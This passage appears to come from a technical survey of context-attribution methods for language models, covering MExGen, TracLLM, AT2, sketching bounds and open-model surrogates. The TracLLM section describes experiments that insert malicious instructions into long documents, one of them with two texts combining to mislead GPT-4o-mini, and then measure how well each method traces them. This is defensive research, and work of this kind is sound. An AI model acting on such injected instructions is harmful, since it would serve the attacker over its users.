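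MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also starts with large units, but it refines them without shortening the text. It scores sentences first, then splits a few important ones into phrases or words and leaves the others whole. For an input of 100 sentences with 20 words each, removing each word separately would take 2,000 runs. Removing each sentence, and then each word of the top three sentences, takes 160. Each run is nearly full length, so MExGen saves less per run than AttriBoT, but its word scores still describe the original input.

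The framework works with several scoring methods, so its results give some idea of how much extra runs help. C-LIME needs several runs per unit, while leave-one-out needs one. In a test that removed the top-ranked units and measured the change in the output, C-LIME scored 2% to 16% higher than leave-one-out across five combinations of model and dataset. Finer detail may matter little to readers, since the researchers surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners and found no significant preference between sentence scores and scores that went down to phrases.

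### Searching a long context for the cause

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, developed a search for the K passages that contribute most to an output. It is meant mainly for finding the text behind a successful attack. The search works as follows:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group, for example with an estimated Shapley value.
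3. Keep the K best groups and discard the rest.
4. Halve each remaining group and go back to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 100 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups and then scores at most ten groups in each of three or four more rounds. It therefore computes at most 48 group scores instead of 100 passage scores, and the text gets shorter in every round.

TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions, because a passage that helps only alongside another one contributes nothing in many of the random orders behind a Shapley value. The final score is the highest of this average, the passage's leave-one-out score and the probability of the output with that passage alone. This makes TracLLM less likely to miss a cause, but the score no longer estimates any single quantity in the earlier sections.

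In the main test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in a long document and had each method return five passages. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, whose documents average about 11,000 words, or 112 passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained part of the malicious instruction, and recall is the share of such passages that the method returned.

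| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley value, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Shapley value, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

TracLLM matched the longer Shapley computation in about a fifth of the time. Recall couldn't reach 1 because some instructions spanned two passages, so more than five passages counted as malicious. Leave-one-out failed because the context contained five copies of the instruction.

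In the last row, giving the model one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, because each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the output. TracLLM did better in harder cases. With only one inserted instruction, average recall over three datasets was 0.93 for TracLLM and 0.84 for single passages. When two inserted texts had to work together to mislead GPT-4o-mini, recall was 0.95 for TracLLM and 0.14 for single passages. It is therefore sensible to try each passage alone first and keep the full search for when that isn't enough. Wang and colleagues recommend TracLLM for uses where speed isn't the main concern, such as investigating an attack afterwards.

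### Learning removal effects from attention

All these methods start again for each new input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pay most of the cost once. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a coefficient θ and computes the score of chunk i as

sᵢ = Σ θₕ · aₕ(i),

where aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to the chunk's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. The sum covers all heads in all layers. Simply averaging attention treats every head as equally informative, while AT2 learns which heads to trust.

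For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers blocked attention to 32 random sets of tokens and measured the probability of the original response. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the sums of the scores predicted the log-odds of the response. This training takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model. Afterwards, scoring a new input took less than half as long as one forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B, and about an eighth as long as a backward pass. The training saves compute overall after about 640 inputs if the alternative is leave-one-out with 101 runs per input, or after about 2,000 if it is ContextCite with 32 runs.

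AT2 did about as well as ContextCite did with many runs, at predicting the effects of random deletions and at finding the five most important sources. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so a user may not need training data that match the inputs.

The coefficients come from experiments that hide about half of the tokens, so AT2's scores, like ContextCite's, are meant to predict average effects. AT2 also uses only the attention from the response to each chunk, so it can misattribute importance when a chunk's content reaches the response through other positions, such as the question's tokens. The coefficients can partly compensate if the direct and indirect routes tend to occur together, but the same coefficients are used for every input.

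### Can the number of calls stop growing with the input?

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, from November 2026, gives a method whose number of model calls doesn't depend on the number of chunks. Each chunk has a weight wᵢ that runs from 0, when the chunk is fully present, to 1, when attention to it is completely blocked. Let φ(w) be the scalar target. Expanding φ around the full input gives the target with only chunk i removed as

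φ(0) + Gᵢ + Aᵢᵢ + higher-order terms,

where Gᵢ is the first derivative for chunk i and A is half the matrix of second derivatives. One backward pass gives Gᵢ for every chunk. The remaining terms correct for curvature, but computing them separately for each chunk would take as many passes as removing the chunks.

A sketch estimates the corrections for all the chunks together. It draws a random number gⱼ for each chunk and computes how the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction g. For chunk i, this gives a value proportional to Σ Aᵢⱼgⱼ. Multiplying by gᵢ and averaging over many random draws leaves Aᵢᵢ, because the terms from other chunks average to zero. Suppose there are two chunks, A₁₁ is 1, A₁₂ is 2, and g₁ and g₂ are each 1 or −1 at random. The estimate for the first chunk is 1 + 2g₁g₂, which is 3 half of the time and −1 the other half, so it averages to 1, the value of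 A₁₁. The actual method uses complex random numbers, which make the same approach work for higher derivatives.

The guarantee relies on an assumption called stability. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ hold all the expansion's coefficients of order r, and let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The target is stable if, for every r ≥ 1 and every B > 0,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ,

with a bound α(B) that doesn't grow with the number of chunks. The coefficients must shrink quickly at higher orders, and the total strength of the interactions must stay limited as the text gets longer. This is plausible if the added text is mostly irrelevant, but not if every new page brings equally strong interactions of its own.

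The noise in a chunk's estimate comes from its interactions with other chunks, so stability also limits the sum of the squared noise over all chunks. If that sum is at most 1, no more than 1/ε chunks can have squared noise above ε. The method scores those chunks directly by removing each one. For the rest, averaging 1/ε sketches reduces the squared noise from at most ε to at most ε², so the typical error is about ε. The number of calls in each step doesn't depend on the number of chunks. The full proof, which must control the errors for all chunks together, gives a number of calls proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε for any fixed chance of failure.

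The researchers also proved a matching lower bound. Any method that can evaluate only the target, its gradient and derivatives along chosen directions needs at least a constant multiple of that number of calls, or of the number of chunks if that is smaller. The proof uses targets with only second-order terms. For these targets, each call gives little more than the product of the matrix A with two chosen vectors, and too few such products can't determine the diagonal of a random matrix. The bound doesn't rule out a faster method that exploits how a particular model works internally.

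These results concern growth rates, and the constants in the proof are large. For ε = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the proof requires about 19,500 calls, so the guarantee improves on direct removal only for inputs with more chunks than that. Proofs of this kind usually give a higher number than is needed in practice. But most of the calls are sketches, which compute higher derivatives and take more compute than a forward pass.

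Stability may also fail for the chunks that matter most. If a head gives a chunk a share s of its attention, fading the chunk by a fraction w changes that share to s(1 − w)/(1 − sw). When this is expanded in powers of w, the coefficients shrink only by a factor of s at each order. For s = 0.9 they shrink by 10% per order, but the theorem's error bound relies on a fourfold reduction.

The experiment was very small. Llama 3.2 1B read 12 paragraphs, one of which described a coating that turns blue when heated, and answered a question about the colour. The researchers scored that paragraph by direct removal and sketched the other 11, using eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability. The new sketches also varied less between trials than an earlier kind. But the sketches left out the paragraph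 with the answer, so the test gives little evidence about stability when an important chunk fades. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and concede that direct removal may be faster for 12 chunks, which seems likely because it would need only 13 ordinary runs.

### When the model is closed

Model APIs usually give no access to gradients or activations. Leave-one-out still works if the API returns the log-probability of a response that the user supplies. Some APIs return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each step, which is enough for a yes-or-no answer but often not for a long response.

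If the API returns only text, the user can delete a chunk, generate a new response and measure its similarity to the original. This measures a different quantity from the drop in log-probability, and each deletion requires a complete new response, whereas scoring a fixed response takes a single pass. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several similarity measures and found that BERTScore, which compares words through their embeddings, came closest to the results from log-probabilities. People in their survey even judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful, but this is weak evidence because they could judge only whether an explanation looked right. TracLLM's results for GPT-4o-mini, which used BLEU (a measure of overlapping word sequences) in place of probabilities, are better evidence that text alone can suffice.

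The alternative is to explain an open model and hope that the closed one behaves the same way. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, each with a short passage. The target was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. They measured prediction fidelity as the squared correlation (r²) between two models' targets across all the questions, and attribution fidelity as r² between the two models' leave-one-out scores for the same sentences.

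For pairs of an open and a closed model, the median was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. Repeated measurements of the same attributions agreed at 0.913 or more, so random noise explains little of the gap. When the chunks were single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions over all pairs of models fell from 0.451 to 0.168. AttriBoT reports a much higher figure of 0.94, but this is a correlation, which becomes 0.88 when squared, and its proxies came from the same family as the large model. The tasks also differ. A yes-or-no judgement may rest on several weak clues, while in HotpotQA a few sentences usually contain the answer.

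The main finding, that models often give the same answer for different reasons, needs some qualification. If two models both answer correctly, their predictions will correlate highly across a mix of "yes" and "no" questions, even if their confidence on individual questions is unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the median correlations were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions, so most of the gap disappeared. Among those that both models answered correctly, attributions correlated more strongly than predictions (0.559 against 0.214).

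An open model was most useful when one sentence strongly supported its answer. In the third of questions where this support was strongest, Qwen 2.5 14B picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other questions, it did so 47% of the time. Other pairs of models showed a similar difference. The open model's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the reliable cases, so one dominant leave-one-out score is a better sign.

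Attention would be a poor basis for the comparison. The average attention to each sentence was strongly correlated across open models (median r² of 0.904), and even the smallest Qwen model attended to much the same text as the larger ones. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's leave-one-out scores (median r² of 0.002), so similar attention patterns are no evidence that two models depend on the same sentences. This result is for attention averaged over heads, so it doesn't contradict AT2, which learns a separate coefficient for each head from removal experiments on the same model.

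Users can compute these fidelity scores only for closed models that return log-probabilities. With such a model, they can remove chunks from its input directly and have little need for an open substitute. The substitute matters most for models that return no log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which returned none when the paper appeared in June 2026. Without log-probabilities, a user can test the sentence that the open model ranks first by asking the closed model the question several times with and without it and counting how often the answer changes.
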